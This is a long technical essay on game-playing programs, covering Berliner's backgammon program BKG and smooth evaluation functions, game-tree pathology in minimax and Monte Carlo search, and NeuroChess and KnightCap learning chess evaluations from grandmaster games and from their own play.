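Berliner moved from chess to backgammon to study evaluation without search. In backgammon, each player rolls two dice to move 15 pieces around the board and off it. A player can also hit an opposing piece that stands alone, which sends it back to the start. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so a program that looks one turn ahead for one side has to consider more than 400 continuations. Berliner's program, BKG, scored the position after each legal play and chose the play with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

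BKG first used a weighted sum with fixed weights, which reflected how much each feature matters on average and were often wrong for the position on the board. Berliner (1977), in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, describes the next step, which was to sort positions into classes and give each class its own weighted sum. BKG played better, but it now made mistakes at the borders between classes. For example, it tended not to release pieces it had trapped, even when this would have led to a race that it was winning, because trapped pieces counted for a lot in the current class and for nothing in the race class.

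Berliner (1979) named the blemish effect in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*. A blemish is a place in the evaluation function where a small change in the position produces a large change in the score. The program rushes to cross a blemish if the score is higher on the other side, and delays crossing for as long as it can if the score is lower, even when the delay hurts its position. This looks like the horizon effect, but Berliner's backgammon program, BKG, behaved this way without searching, so the fault had to be in its evaluation function.

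His main example comes from chess. A king should stay in a corner while many pieces are on the board, and move to the centre in the endgame, when few are left to attack it. A programmer who writes this as a rule has to define when the endgame begins, perhaps as the point when the material falls below a fixed amount. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, shows a position just above such a limit. White's king is in the corner, Black's is in the centre, and Black offers to trade rooks. After the trade, the position would count as an endgame, and the rule would rate White's king as badly placed. The program, playing White, therefore moves its rook away, which strengthens Black's rook and only delays the endgame.

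This example uses invented numbers to show how the step produces this choice. Each side has two rooks, which makes 20 points of pieces on the board, and the endgame begins below 15. White's king position is worth +0.5 before the endgame and −0.5 in it. Trading a pair of rooks leaves 10 points and so lowers White's score by 1.0, while moving the rook away does real damage worth only 0.3, so the program moves the rook. Under a smooth rule, the king's value would fall steadily from +0.5 with 50 points of pieces on the board to −0.5 with none. It would be −0.1 at 20 points and −0.3 at 10, so the trade would lower the score by only 0.2 and the program would prefer it to moving the rook.

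| Rule for the king | Score after trading rooks | Score after moving the rook away |
|---|---|---|
| Step at 15 points | −0.5 | +0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 |
| Smooth change | −0.3 | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 |

With the step, the program moves the rook away, but with the smooth rule it trades. The smooth rule still slightly discourages trades, but this one changes the king's value by only 0.2, which is less than the damage from avoiding it.

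Berliner suspected that the same fault explained why Samuel's checkers program had not played better with nonlinear terms, since Samuel's binary terms jump from 0 to 1 and the entries in his signature tables change in steps. He had seen the effect in older versions of BKG but had not tested for it in Samuel's program.

### The suicide construction

A programmer can make the weight of one feature depend on another by multiplying the two. Berliner illustrated how this can go wrong with a rule to minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain times its duration. People take this as advice to reduce both. But if the pain is severe and hard to relieve, a program can lower the product most easily by ending the patient's life, which cuts the duration to zero. It may recommend this even if another term puts a high value on survival, because a product can grow large enough to outweigh everything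 else. Berliner called a term a suicide construction if the program can change one of its factors in a generally undesirable direction.

The same thing can happen in a hypothetical chess program. Its programmer notices that an attack on the king is more dangerous when some of the defender's pieces are shut out on the far side of the board, so the evaluation function subtracts the strength of the attack times the number of pieces shut out. If White faces an attack of strength 4 and has two bishops shut out, with material otherwise level, the score is −4 × 2 = −8.

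Now suppose White gives one of these bishops away for nothing. White loses 3 points of material, but only one piece is still shut out, so the score is −3 − 4 × 1 = −7. This is one point better than before, although the attack is just as strong and White has gained no defenders. Giving away the other bishop as well would bring the score to −6. The programmer meant the count of shut-out pieces to fall when a piece returns to the defence, but it also falls when the piece leaves the board. In this example, giving up a shut-out piece raises the score whenever the attack's strength is greater than the piece's value, so if the attack had strength 6, giving up a shut-out rook would raise it too.

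Berliner's remedy was to freeze the factor that the program could misuse. The program counts the shut-out pieces once, in the position on the board, and uses that number for every position it considers on that turn. With the count held at 2, giving away a bishop leads to −3 − 4 × 2 = −11, which is worse than −8, so the program no longer has an incentive to do it. However, a move that brings a bishop back to defend the king also gets no credit from this term. Berliner accepted that freezing makes a program insensitive to some changes and recommended it for factors that only need to be roughly right.

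### Berliner's remedy and its results

Berliner combined these repairs in a method he called SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients. The score keeps the form of a weighted sum,

$$V = A_1F_1 + A_2F_2 + \cdots + A_nF_n$$

where each F is a smooth function of some features of the position. The weights A are no longer constants. Each is either a frozen value or an application coefficient, a quantity that changes with the position, but only slowly from one move to the next. The stage of the game is one, if the program measures it on a continuous scale. Another is how far one side is ahead, which Berliner expressed for chess as the difference between the two sides' scores divided by their sum. A game needs dozens of features, he found, but only about six application coefficients. The exact shape of the smooth curves did not seem to matter much.

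A coefficient that changes slowly limits how much the program can gain by manipulating it. One move can change the stage of the game only slightly, so no move can win a large bonus by changing the stage, but the weights still adapt over twenty moves.

Berliner compared BKG 8.0, the last version without the method, with several versions that had it. On problems from an intermediate textbook, BKG 8.0 scored 45% and BKG 9.7 scored 66%. BKG 8.0 could attempt only 74 of the 77 problems, and Berliner had used the problems to set some of its parameters, but not those of BKG 9.7. Against the best backgammon computer on sale, BKG 8.0 took 56% of the points and BKG 9.7 took 78%. BKG 9.7 took 64% of the points against BKG 8.0, according to the 1979 paper. The 1980 article gives 62.1% in one place and 61.1% in another, for tests that included the next version. Berliner considered even a 60% share an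 extreme advantage in a game with so much luck.

These gains are large, but they may not come from smoothness alone. The newer versions also contained 15 to 20% more knowledge about backgammon, and BKG 9.7 had taken about eight more months of one person's work. Berliner argued that the extra knowledge could not account for such an improvement, but he reported no test of the same knowledge with and without the rough borders, which would have isolated the effect of smoothness. He also observed that BKG had stopped making certain serious errors that it used to make occasionally. This is more direct evidence, though he gave no count of the errors.

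### The match with Villa

On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa of Italy, who had won the world championship a day earlier. BKG won the seven-point match 7–1 and took the $5,000 prize. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at a board or card game.

The match lasted only five games. Backgammon players can offer to double the stake during a game, which is how BKG scored seven points from four wins. Berliner (1980) describes in *Computer Backgammon* how the dice helped BKG in the third game. BKG accepted a double that it should have declined, and Villa was on the way to winning until a series of bad rolls forced him to leave a piece exposed. BKG later hit one of his pieces and won, which made the score 5–0.

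In the last game, BKG was behind in the race. Over the next twelve turns, it rolled 31 points more than Villa. Based on the spread Berliner gives for a single roll, luck that good happens about 7% of the time. Even after that, BKG had only about a 20% chance of winning, but it rolled a double six, which took its last four pieces off the board.

Berliner later analyzed the games and found that BKG had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 decisions where it had a choice. Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time, and Berliner judged him the better player. He estimated that a good intermediate player would win a match this short against a world-class opponent about one time in three. The result therefore adds little evidence for SNAC, and the longer tests against BKG 8.0 are better evidence.

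Before the match, Berliner had worried that an expert might play strangely and draw BKG into unusual positions, where it would make serious mistakes. This did not happen, but Villa had little reason or opportunity to try. The players expected BKG to be no better than the weak machines sold in shops, and the robot representing it had got caught in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony. Villa also had only five games to find out what an unfamiliar program misjudged, whereas the masters who beat chess engines in blocked positions had been able to try repeatedly.

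## Mathematical models in which deeper search gives worse moves

Berliner studied faults in individual programs, and deeper search fixed many of those faults. Around 1980, Donald Beal in London and Dana Nau in the United States independently tried to calculate how much deeper search should help in general, using simplified games and evaluation functions that made random errors. Both found that the scores became less reliable as minimax passed them up the tree. In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) recalls this as a puzzle, because minimax search was improving real programs almost everywhere. Researchers use the term game-tree pathology for this effect, in which searching deeper leads to worse moves unless the search reaches the end of the game.

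### How errors grow or shrink on the way up

Suppose that every position is either won or lost, that each player always has two possible moves, and that the evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at random. A program can score the current position directly. Or it can score the two successors, the positions one move later, and judge the current position won if at least one of them looks won. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, worked out how often this second method fails. In their result, "won" and "lost" refer to the player who is choosing the move:

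| True values of the successors | The search is wrong if | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both lost | at least one score is wrong | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| One won, one lost | the won successor looks lost and the other score is right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both won | both scores are wrong | 0.1² = 1% |

Looking ahead is better than scoring the position directly unless both successors are lost. In that case, overrating either successor makes the position look won, so the program has two chances to err. Any game that both sides can win contains such positions.

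Whether errors grow overall depends on how common each kind of position is. In Beal's model, the two successors have independent values, and the proportion of positions that are lost for the player to move is the same at every depth. A position is lost if both successors are won for the opponent, so this proportion k satisfies k = (1 − k)², which gives 38.2%. Another 47.2% of positions have one winning move and 14.6% have two. The average error rate after looking one move ahead is therefore

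$$0.382 \times 19\% + 0.472 \times 9\% + 0.146 \times 1\% \approx 11.7\%$$

Repeating the calculation for more moves gives the first row of the next table. The other rows use a different mix, in which the two successors have the same value more often.

| Positions with one winning and one losing move | Scored directly | 1 move ahead | 2 moves | 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (independent values) | 10% | 11.7% | 14.1% | 19.3% |
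| 20% | 10% | 10.7% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

In the last row, the successors of a position always have the same value. One move ahead, the error rate is 19% for lost positions and 1% for won ones. At the next level up, the other player chooses. If the position is won for that player, both successors have an error rate of 19%, and the search fails only if both scores are wrong, which happens 3.6% of the time. If it is lost, both successors have an error rate of 1%, and the search fails if either score is wrong, which happens 2% of the time. The average is 2.8%. No choice would matter in such a game, but in the middle row one position in five offers a real choice, and looking two or four moves ahead still reduces the errors.

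### The board-splitting game

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, invented a game for measuring the efficiency of search methods. It starts with a grid of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or a 0. The first player cuts the grid in half vertically and discards one half. The second player does the same horizontally, and they continue in turn until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins, and otherwise the opponent wins.

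Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, used this game to test minimax search with a natural evaluation function, the number of 1s left on the board. He gave each square a 38.2% chance of containing a 1, because with any other probability the same player wins almost every large board. The function becomes more accurate towards the end of the game. A program that only compares the counts after each of its two possible moves chooses correctly 60.1% of the time with 14 moves left, and 90.2% with four left. Nau counted only decisions between a winning and a losing move, so guessing would be right half the time.

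A deeper search therefore uses more accurate scores, but its choices still get worse. Nau then changed how the board is filled, so that neighbouring positions have similar values. In this second version, he gave every possible move a value of +1 or −1 at random and put a 1 in a square if the moves leading to it added up to more than zero. The rules and the evaluation function stayed the same. With 14 moves left, the program chose correctly this often:

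| Search depth | Random squares | Similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 91.8% |
| 6 | 57.0% | 94.6% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

On boards with random squares, searching 12 moves ahead is no better than choosing at random, but searching 13 moves ahead would be perfect. The figures for boards where neighbouring squares are similar come from a simulation of 3,200 boards.

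### Nau's theorem

In 1980, Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, had proved a more general result for another family of games. In these games, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones, and all positions have m + n moves. The evaluation function gives each position one of a fixed set of scores. Its errors are independent of each other and equally likely at every depth, and it is as likely to underrate a won position by a given amount as to overrate a lost one. Let P be the list of probabilities with which it gives each score to a won position, and let D be the probability that a search of depth d chooses a correct move. Then

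$$\lim_{d\to\infty} D_{m,n}(P,d) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

for almost every P and for all but finitely many values of m and n. The right-hand side is the chance of picking a correct move at random. If one move in ten is correct, a very deep search that stops short of the end finds it about 10% of the time. The deeper the search, the more likely it is that minimax gives all the moves the same score, and the program then has to choose among them at random.

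This differs from exploiting an evaluation function. In Nau's model, deeper search loses the information that separates good moves from bad ones, and in the limit the program plays as well as a random player. A program that steers towards overrated positions can play worse than random, like the hypothetical chess program that gives away its shut-out bishops because doing so raises its score. Nau also assumed that errors occur independently, so no particular kind of position is overrated and an opponent has no pattern to learn. His theorem does show that deeper search can give worse moves even when the evaluation function has no systematic errors.

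### Why chess and checkers programs improve with depth

Kaindl's *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* reports a tournament between versions of Belle, a chess machine, that differed only in search depth. The version that searched three half-moves was rated 1091 and the one that searched eight was rated 2320, an average gain of about 250 points per half-move. Nau's models could not explain such a gain, so researchers looked for what the models had left out.

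One proposed explanation was the similarity of neighbouring positions, which removed the pathology from the board-splitting game. In chess, a move usually changes the position only a little, so a side that is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves. Beal and, separately, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams reached this explanation in 1982. According to Kaindl, Beal checked it on the endgame of king and pawn against king, for which a complete table of results exists, and found enough similarity to make search beneficial.

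Pearl agreed that similarity could cure the pathology but doubted that chess had enough similarity, because a player can spoil almost any good position with one bad move. He argued that deeper search helps because games are full of traps, moves that end the game early. A program can score these endings exactly, and the positions just before them almost as well. Abramson found some support for this in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*. A program that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree played worse as it searched deeper, but one that also recognised them higher up did not.

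Kaindl disputed both of Pearl's points as they apply to chess. A program that examines every legal move spends most of its time on positions that follow a blunder, and these are usually so good for one side that one more mistake would not lose the advantage. Checkmates and stalemates were also rare, usually making up less than 0.1% of the search tree in statistics from the chess program Merlin at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship. Kaindl added that search helps even when it finds no such ending. If traps include forced losses of material, they are much more common, and Kaindl considered avoiding them one of the main tasks of search.

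Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, found another reason by keeping Beal's design but giving positions real numbers as values, with random noise of the same size at every depth. Suppose positive values are wins and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The evaluation function then scores a win worth 0.5 as a loss 31% of the time, but a win worth 3 only about 0.1% of the time. If the current position is close to even, positions a few moves away are too, while those much further ahead can be clearly won or lost. A deeper search therefore scores wins as losses less often.

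Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* describes how taking a maximum can also reduce the error. Suppose two successors are worth 5 and 4 to the player to move, and each score is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The position is worth 5, and the four equally likely search results are 7, 7, 6 and 3. In the third case, the program scores the better move at 3, but it scores the other move at 6, so the result is only 1 too high. The root-mean-square error falls from 2 for a single score to about 1.8 for the maximum. The average result is still 0.75 too high, as the winner's curse predicts.

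The advantage disappears if the evaluation function has too few possible scores. Minimax discards extreme scores at each level, so a small set soon shrinks to two values, and it shrinks faster when there are more moves to choose from. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) found that minimax search got worse with depth in artificial games whose neighbouring positions had little in common, even with finely graded scores drawn from the actual distribution of a chess engine's evaluations. They suggest that how the errors are distributed matters as well as the number of possible scores.

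Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, tested a real endgame, king and rook against king. They added random noise to a table of the exact number of moves to checkmate in 28,056 positions, and White chose the move with the lowest number. After the search, the numbers were too low on average, so White was too optimistic, and at many noise levels their overall error did not improve with depth. When the initial noise was below about three moves, White still played better with deeper search, until the gains levelled off. The researchers explain that the search made every option look too good by a similar amount, which left the ranking of the moves intact. When they subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth.

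Even in games where deeper search helps overall, it can do harm in some positions. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reviews a 2010 study by Nau and others that found pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgames. The study also found pathology throughout Kalah, an African game in which players sow seeds into pits, if players had enough moves to choose from. It attributed pathology to many available moves, few possible scores and little similarity between neighbouring positions. Pearl's explanation depends on the benefit of having some reliably scored positions, which the study treated as a special case of similarity.

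### Search over random scores

Beal and Smith (1994) replaced a chess program's evaluation function with random numbers. The program played at random when it looked one move ahead, but its play improved rapidly as they increased the search depth.

Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*, explain this by the number of moves available to each side. Suppose scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, with high scores good for White, and one White move leaves Black three replies while another leaves 30. Black picks the reply with the lowest score. The lowest of three random numbers averages 0.25 and the lowest of 30 averages about 0.03, so White usually prefers the move that leaves Black fewer replies. One level deeper, White picks the highest score among its own next moves, so having more moves helps White. The search therefore favours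 positions where White has many moves and Black has few. In chess, these are often good positions, partly because a side with more pieces usually has more moves.

A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which would improve the program's play even if mobility did not. The Chess Programming Wiki describes separating the two effects by comparing the program with one that searches just as deep but scores every unfinished position as zero.

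Levene and Fenner proved that deeper search helps only under certain conditions, such as a large enough difference in mobility between good and bad moves further down the tree. If every position has the same number of moves, as in the board-splitting game, random scores favour no move. Since the evaluation function contains no information, the preference for mobility comes from the search and the rules of the game. It helps in chess because mobility correlates with winning. In a game where having more moves was a disadvantage, the same preference would lead the program towards bad positions.

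### Searches that keep track of errors

Wilson and colleagues designed error-minimizing minimax, a version of minimax that calculates how likely each score is to be wrong. At every position, it compares the evaluation function's direct score with the score from searching further and keeps the more reliable one.

In their example, the evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time. Player 1 chooses between B and C, and player 2 then chooses between two further positions. Both positions after B look lost for player 2, so search evaluates B as lost for player 2, with an error rate of 19%. Applying the evaluation function directly to B gives the same result with an error rate of 10%, so the program uses that instead. After C, one position looks won for player 2, and the program uses the search result because its error rate, 9%, is slightly lower than that of the direct score. Player 1 therefore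 appears to have a win through B. This is wrong only if the evaluation of B is wrong and that of C is right, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%. Ordinary minimax, which would use the search result for B too, would have an error rate of 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.3%.

In tests on 10,000 random board-splitting games with an artificial error rate of 10%, this method was the only one of three that did not get worse with depth. The others were ordinary minimax and the product rule, which multiplies probabilities of winning instead of taking maxima and minima. When the programs evaluated positions by counting 1s instead, the product rule did slightly better than the new method. Zuckerman and colleagues later tested the method with an error rate of 20%. At a depth of seven moves, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. Its accuracy dropped slightly at nine moves, which they attribute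 to cases where it mistook a lost position for a won one or the reverse.

They also matched it against minimax in 10,000 random games of simplified Kalah at each search depth, and it won more games than minimax at every depth. But both programs searched equally deep, which favours the new method. With equal time, minimax with alpha-beta could search deeper, because it can skip moves that the new method has to examine. Zuckerman and colleagues expect the new method to be at a serious disadvantage in games without pathology.

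The method also assumes that errors are independent, but an evaluation function that misjudges a position usually misjudges its successors too. Suppose two won successors always share an error. The chance that the function misjudges both is then 10%, not 1%, so a program that assumed independence would be far too confident. With two lost successors, the chance that it overrates at least one falls from 19% to 10%. Looking one move ahead then neither reduces nor increases errors. An opponent can exploit a shared error many times, and a method that assumes independent errors will underestimate that danger.

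### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with more visits. They studied its most common form, UCT, which chooses the next move to explore much as KataGo does but without a network's prior. For a position s and a move a, it adds a bonus to the average score Q:

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(a)}}$$

Here n counts visits, and a larger c spreads them more evenly.

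One model generates artificial game trees from the root down. If the player to move has a win, one randomly chosen move keeps it, and each other move loses with probability γ, called the critical rate. If the position is lost, all moves lose. At γ = 0, every move from a won position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

In a game with two moves per position and γ = 1, the player to move has one winning move and one losing one. The proportion of positions won for that player, counting all positions a given number of moves later, is as follows:

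| Moves played after the choice | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 points |

The difference halves with each move. If the search spreads its visits evenly, more of them fall deep in the tree as the tree grows. The two sides look almost the same there, so the averages for the two moves converge. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that for γ = 1 this causes pathology even if every score is correct, provided that c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for N visits. The evaluation function then has no error to exploit, and minimax would choose correctly with the same scores, so the pathology comes entirely from the averaging.

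The proof requires extreme exploration, with c at about 330 for 100 visits, but in their experiments pathology appeared at much lower values of c. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, with trees 50 moves deep, and gave the program between 10 and 100,000 visits. Its scores were imperfect and came from the distribution of evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish 13. At γ = 1, more visits eventually made decisions worse under every setting they tried. At γ = 0.9, this happened mostly with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared.

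Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches in place of true values. In 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, the rate was above 0.9. Unlike in their model, the rate in chess changes from position to position. They did not test whether more visits make a chess program play worse. They found few signs of the problem in Pearl's board-splitting game, though they could test only small boards. They recommend that anyone using UCT plot the quality of its decisions against the number of visits before relying on a longer search.

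## NeuroChess: an evaluation learned from grandmaster games

Beal and Nau assumed that an evaluation function's errors are random. A program that learns from recorded games can also pick up systematic errors, because the games reflect how the players chose their moves. This happened to NeuroChess, which Sebastian Thrun built at the University of Bonn. It learned largely from grandmasters' games and came to overrate positions with its queen in the centre of the board.

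### Two networks

In *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), Thrun set out to learn an evaluation function from the results of games. Gerald Tesauro had recently done this for backgammon with TD-Gammon, which learned by playing itself and could compete with the best human players. Similar attempts in chess and Go had been less successful.

NeuroChess scored each position with a neural network whose input was 175 features of that position. It used features because a small change on the board can change a position's value enormously, while a neural network's output tends to change smoothly. Hans Berliner supplied the features, and Thrun wrote that the program would have played much worse without him.

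The network learned by a form of temporal-difference learning. A final position had a target of 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The target for any earlier position came from the network's own score two half-moves later:

$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = \gamma\, V(s_{t+2})$$

Here s_t is the position after t half-moves, and γ is 0.98. A certain win 40 half-moves away is worth 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so quick wins score higher than slow ones. When Thrun left γ out, learning failed completely.

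A network that scores every position 0 satisfies this equation everywhere except at the end of a game. Samuel used a fixed piece term to prevent this useless solution. A game of 80 half-moves gives only one target based on the final result, compared with about 80 others. Thrun therefore made the learning rate 20 times as high for final positions, a factor he found by experiment.

Learning from results alone takes many games. Thrun's example is a knight that forks the king and queen, so the player must save the king and lose the queen. A network would need quite a few examples of forks to learn that the queen's position relative to the knight matters and the number of weak pawns does not.

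To speed this up, Thrun first trained a second network, M, on 120,000 expert games. It took the 175 features of a position and predicted what they would be two half-moves later. Thrun used it to estimate how much each feature should affect the score:

$$\frac{\partial V^{\text{target}}(s_t)}{\partial s_t} \approx \gamma\,\frac{\partial V(s_{t+2})}{\partial s_{t+2}}\,\frac{\partial M(s_t)}{\partial s_t}$$

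The last factor is how much a small change in the current position would change the position expected two half-moves later, and the factor before it is how much that later change would affect the score. Suppose one feature measures whether a black knight forks White's king and queen. According to M, a small increase in this feature lowers the expected number of white queens by 0.8 times that increase, and the evaluation network adds 0.5 for a queen. The target slope is then 0.98 × 0.5 × (−0.8), or about −0.39. The number of weak pawns hardly affects whether the queen survives, so this calculation gives it a slope near zero. Thrun trained the evaluation network to match these slopes as well as the target scores, so a single fork could teach it which features mattered.

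### Results against GNU Chess

Thrun tested the program against GNU Chess, a free program that researchers often used as a benchmark. Both programs used GNU Chess's search, so they differed only in their evaluation functions. With both searching two half-moves ahead, NeuroChess won this many games:

| Games | Wins without the second network | Wins with it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 85 |
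| 2,000 | 190 | 215 |
| 2,400 | 239 | 316 |

With the second network, NeuroChess won about 13% of the 2,400 games, compared with 10% without it. The second network seems to have been a handicap at first and an advantage later. If the figures are running totals, as they appear to be, the full program won 101 of the last 400 games, or about 25%, so it was playing better by the end than its overall win rate suggests. When GNU Chess searched four half-moves ahead and NeuroChess still searched two, NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400 games, or 3 without the second network.

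NeuroChess was also slow. Evaluating a large network took about a hundred times as long as computing an optimized weighted sum like GNU Chess's, so GNU Chess could have searched much deeper in a match with equal time per move.

Thrun printed one game that he considered typical. NeuroChess, playing White, brought its queen to the centre on moves 2 and 3. Black attacked the queen with one knight and then the other, and NeuroChess had to move it again on move 6. NeuroChess still won by checkmate on move 67. Thrun concluded from this and other games that the program had learned to protect its pieces, trade them and guard its king. But he called its openings "incredibly poor" and blamed them for many of its draws and losses.

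### Why the queen went to the centre

Thrun's general explanation for the poor openings was that temporal-difference learning passes information back from the end of the game, so the opening is the last part to benefit. He explained the queen moves separately, in a footnote. When a grandmaster moves the queen to the centre, it is usually safe there, so a central queen was associated with winning in the database, and the network learned to score it highly.

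An invented example of 1,000 positions from grandmaster games shows how this correlation can be real and still lead to bad moves. In some positions the queen would be safe in the centre, and in the others the opponent could gain time by chasing it away.

| | Queen in the centre | Queen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Centre safe | 63 wins in 90 (70%) | 60 wins in 100 (60%) |
| Centre unsafe | 2 wins in 10 (20%) | 360 wins in 800 (45%) |
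| All positions | 65 wins in 100 (65%) | 420 wins in 900 (47%) |

An evaluation function that doesn't account for safety learns only the bottom row, and scores a central queen at 65% and any other queen at 47%. These scores are correct predictions for grandmaster games. But suppose a program uses these scores to choose its moves and puts its queen in the centre in all 1,000 positions. The centre is safe in only 190 of them, where the program wins 70%. It wins 20% of the other 810, for a total of 295 wins, or about 30%. If it had always kept its queen out of the centre, it would have won about 48%.

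The 65% score depended on the grandmasters' judgement about when to move the queen, and the program does not copy that judgement. More grandmaster games would not help, because 100,000 positions in the same proportions would give the same 65%. The evaluation function would have to take the queen's safety into account, and even then it would have only ten examples of an unsafe central queen to learn from. The network that played the game Thrun printed had no hidden units, so it could only add up the separate effects of its features. Unless one of the 175 features already combined the queen's position with its safety, the network could not learn that a central queen is good only when it is safe.

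Search did not correct the mistake either. A search of three half-moves can detect a threat to the queen, but the queen can usually move away. Moving it again loses time, and the program will avoid this only if its evaluation function penalizes lost time.

The same confusion arises outside games. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on flawed training data, cites press reports about a network that detected skin cancer from photographs. The network was more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure only the growths that worry them. The ruler may help predict malignancy as long as doctors keep using rulers this way, but removing it from the picture would not improve the patient's health.

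### How self-play removed the fault, and its cost

NeuroChess began each training game with a random number of moves from a grandmaster game, then played the rest against itself. For the version that played the game printed in the paper, about 90% of the training positions came from expert play. Thrun reported that the preference for a central queen disappeared when he increased the share of self-play, though he gave no figures.

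The invented table would predict this. A program that overrates a central queen will put its queen there in all kinds of positions, including the unsafe ones that grandmasters avoid. Suppose self-play adds 1,000 positions with a central queen, and the program wins 295 of them, as calculated above. Together with the records, that makes 360 wins in 1,100 positions, or 33%. This is less than the 47% for a queen elsewhere, so the program would stop moving its queen to the centre. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues more generally that biased data tends to be self-limiting for a system that keeps learning from its own actions, because its mistakes become new counterexamples.

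The correction works only if the opponent punishes the mistake, and in self-play the opponent is the same program. Self-play also took more computing time, because NeuroChess had to search for each move and score the positions with its slow network, whereas it could read a grandmaster's move from the database. Thrun wrote that more self-play drastically increased the training time, and his experiments already took between two days and two weeks on up to 20 workstations. AlphaGo's developers, who also began with human games, later had enough computing power for self-play on a far larger scale.

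### The story of Michie's queen sacrifice

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, tells a better-known story with a similar lesson in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017). In the early 1980s, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and a few colleagues gave a learning program hundreds of thousands of positions from grandmaster games. The program judged positions more accurately than conventional programs did. But when it played a game, it developed its pieces, started an attack, gave up its queen for almost nothing and soon lost. According to Kasparov, grandmasters nearly always win when they sacrifice a queen, so the program had learned that giving up the queen leads to victory.

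The explanation is plausible. Grandmasters sacrifice a queen only after working out that they will get enough in return, just as they move it to the centre only when it is safe there. Resignations would strengthen the effect. Grandmasters who lose a queen by mistake usually resign soon afterwards, and those who play on without one usually have good reason to, so the records contain few positions that follow such blunders.

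The evidence that it happened is weak. Kasparov's account is second-hand, and it appeared more than thirty years after the events and ten years after Michie's death. He does not name the program or give the moves. Online versions have changed the details. One omits Michie and the date, replaces the positions with hundreds of thousands of whole games, and has the program immediately give up its queen for a random pawn.

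*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes how a similar story developed. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. The essay documents many conflicting versions but identifies no original source. The story probably began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network might only be detecting brightness. Later versions apparently reported his suggestion as a finding.

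The Michie story is better supported than that, since it has a named researcher and an approximate date. It may well be true, but NeuroChess is the safer example because Thrun described the fault in his own program and printed a game that shows it.

### KnightCap and real opponents

KnightCap, the chess program that learned on an internet server, trained on the consequences of its own moves from the start. *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) reports that 308 games over three days raised its rating from 1650 to 2150. Their *TDLeaf(λ)* paper gives a slightly lower final rating, but their *KnightCap* paper gives a standard deviation of about 50 points for all these ratings. They repeated the experiment twice, with similar results.

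If KnightCap overrated some kind of position, it would head for such positions, and its opponents could show it what was wrong with them. Baxter and colleagues thought this was a major reason for its progress. Strong opponents took advantage of its weak play to force it into positions it misjudged. A program that plays itself also finds positions it misjudges, but they may not be the ones that matter against other players. KnightCap's opponents also got stronger as it did, because most people on the server preferred to play someone of about their own strength.

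Like Samuel, Baxter and colleagues had to stop their program from learning the wrong lesson from an opponent's blunders. They ignored any rise in the score after an opponent's move that KnightCap had not predicted. In a later experiment, they ignored such rises only against lower-rated opponents, because predicting a stronger player's blunders is useful.

KnightCap's evaluation function had a separate term for moving the queen early, so it could have learned to avoid NeuroChess's mistake. The published graphs of its weights cover castling and doubled pawns but not this term.

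KnightCap also started with sensible piece values, so its success does not show how much of the difference from NeuroChess came from the choice of training games. When Baxter and colleagues set every weight to the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating started at about 1250 and reached only about 1550 after more than 1,000 games. The copy trained by self-play lost heavily, which is better evidence that real opponents helped, because that copy had the same starting weights and played nearly twice as many training games.

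Even against real opponents, KnightCap did not learn to play openings well. Its rating stalled at around 2150, mainly because it had no opening book and kept playing into the same bad lines. Baxter and colleagues added a method for learning a book, and KnightCap then reached 2400 to 2500 on a second server, where ratings ran 200 to 250 points higher than on the first. Faster programs that searched deeper still beat it routinely. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation function could easily fix this, because it would have to recognise tactics without searching.

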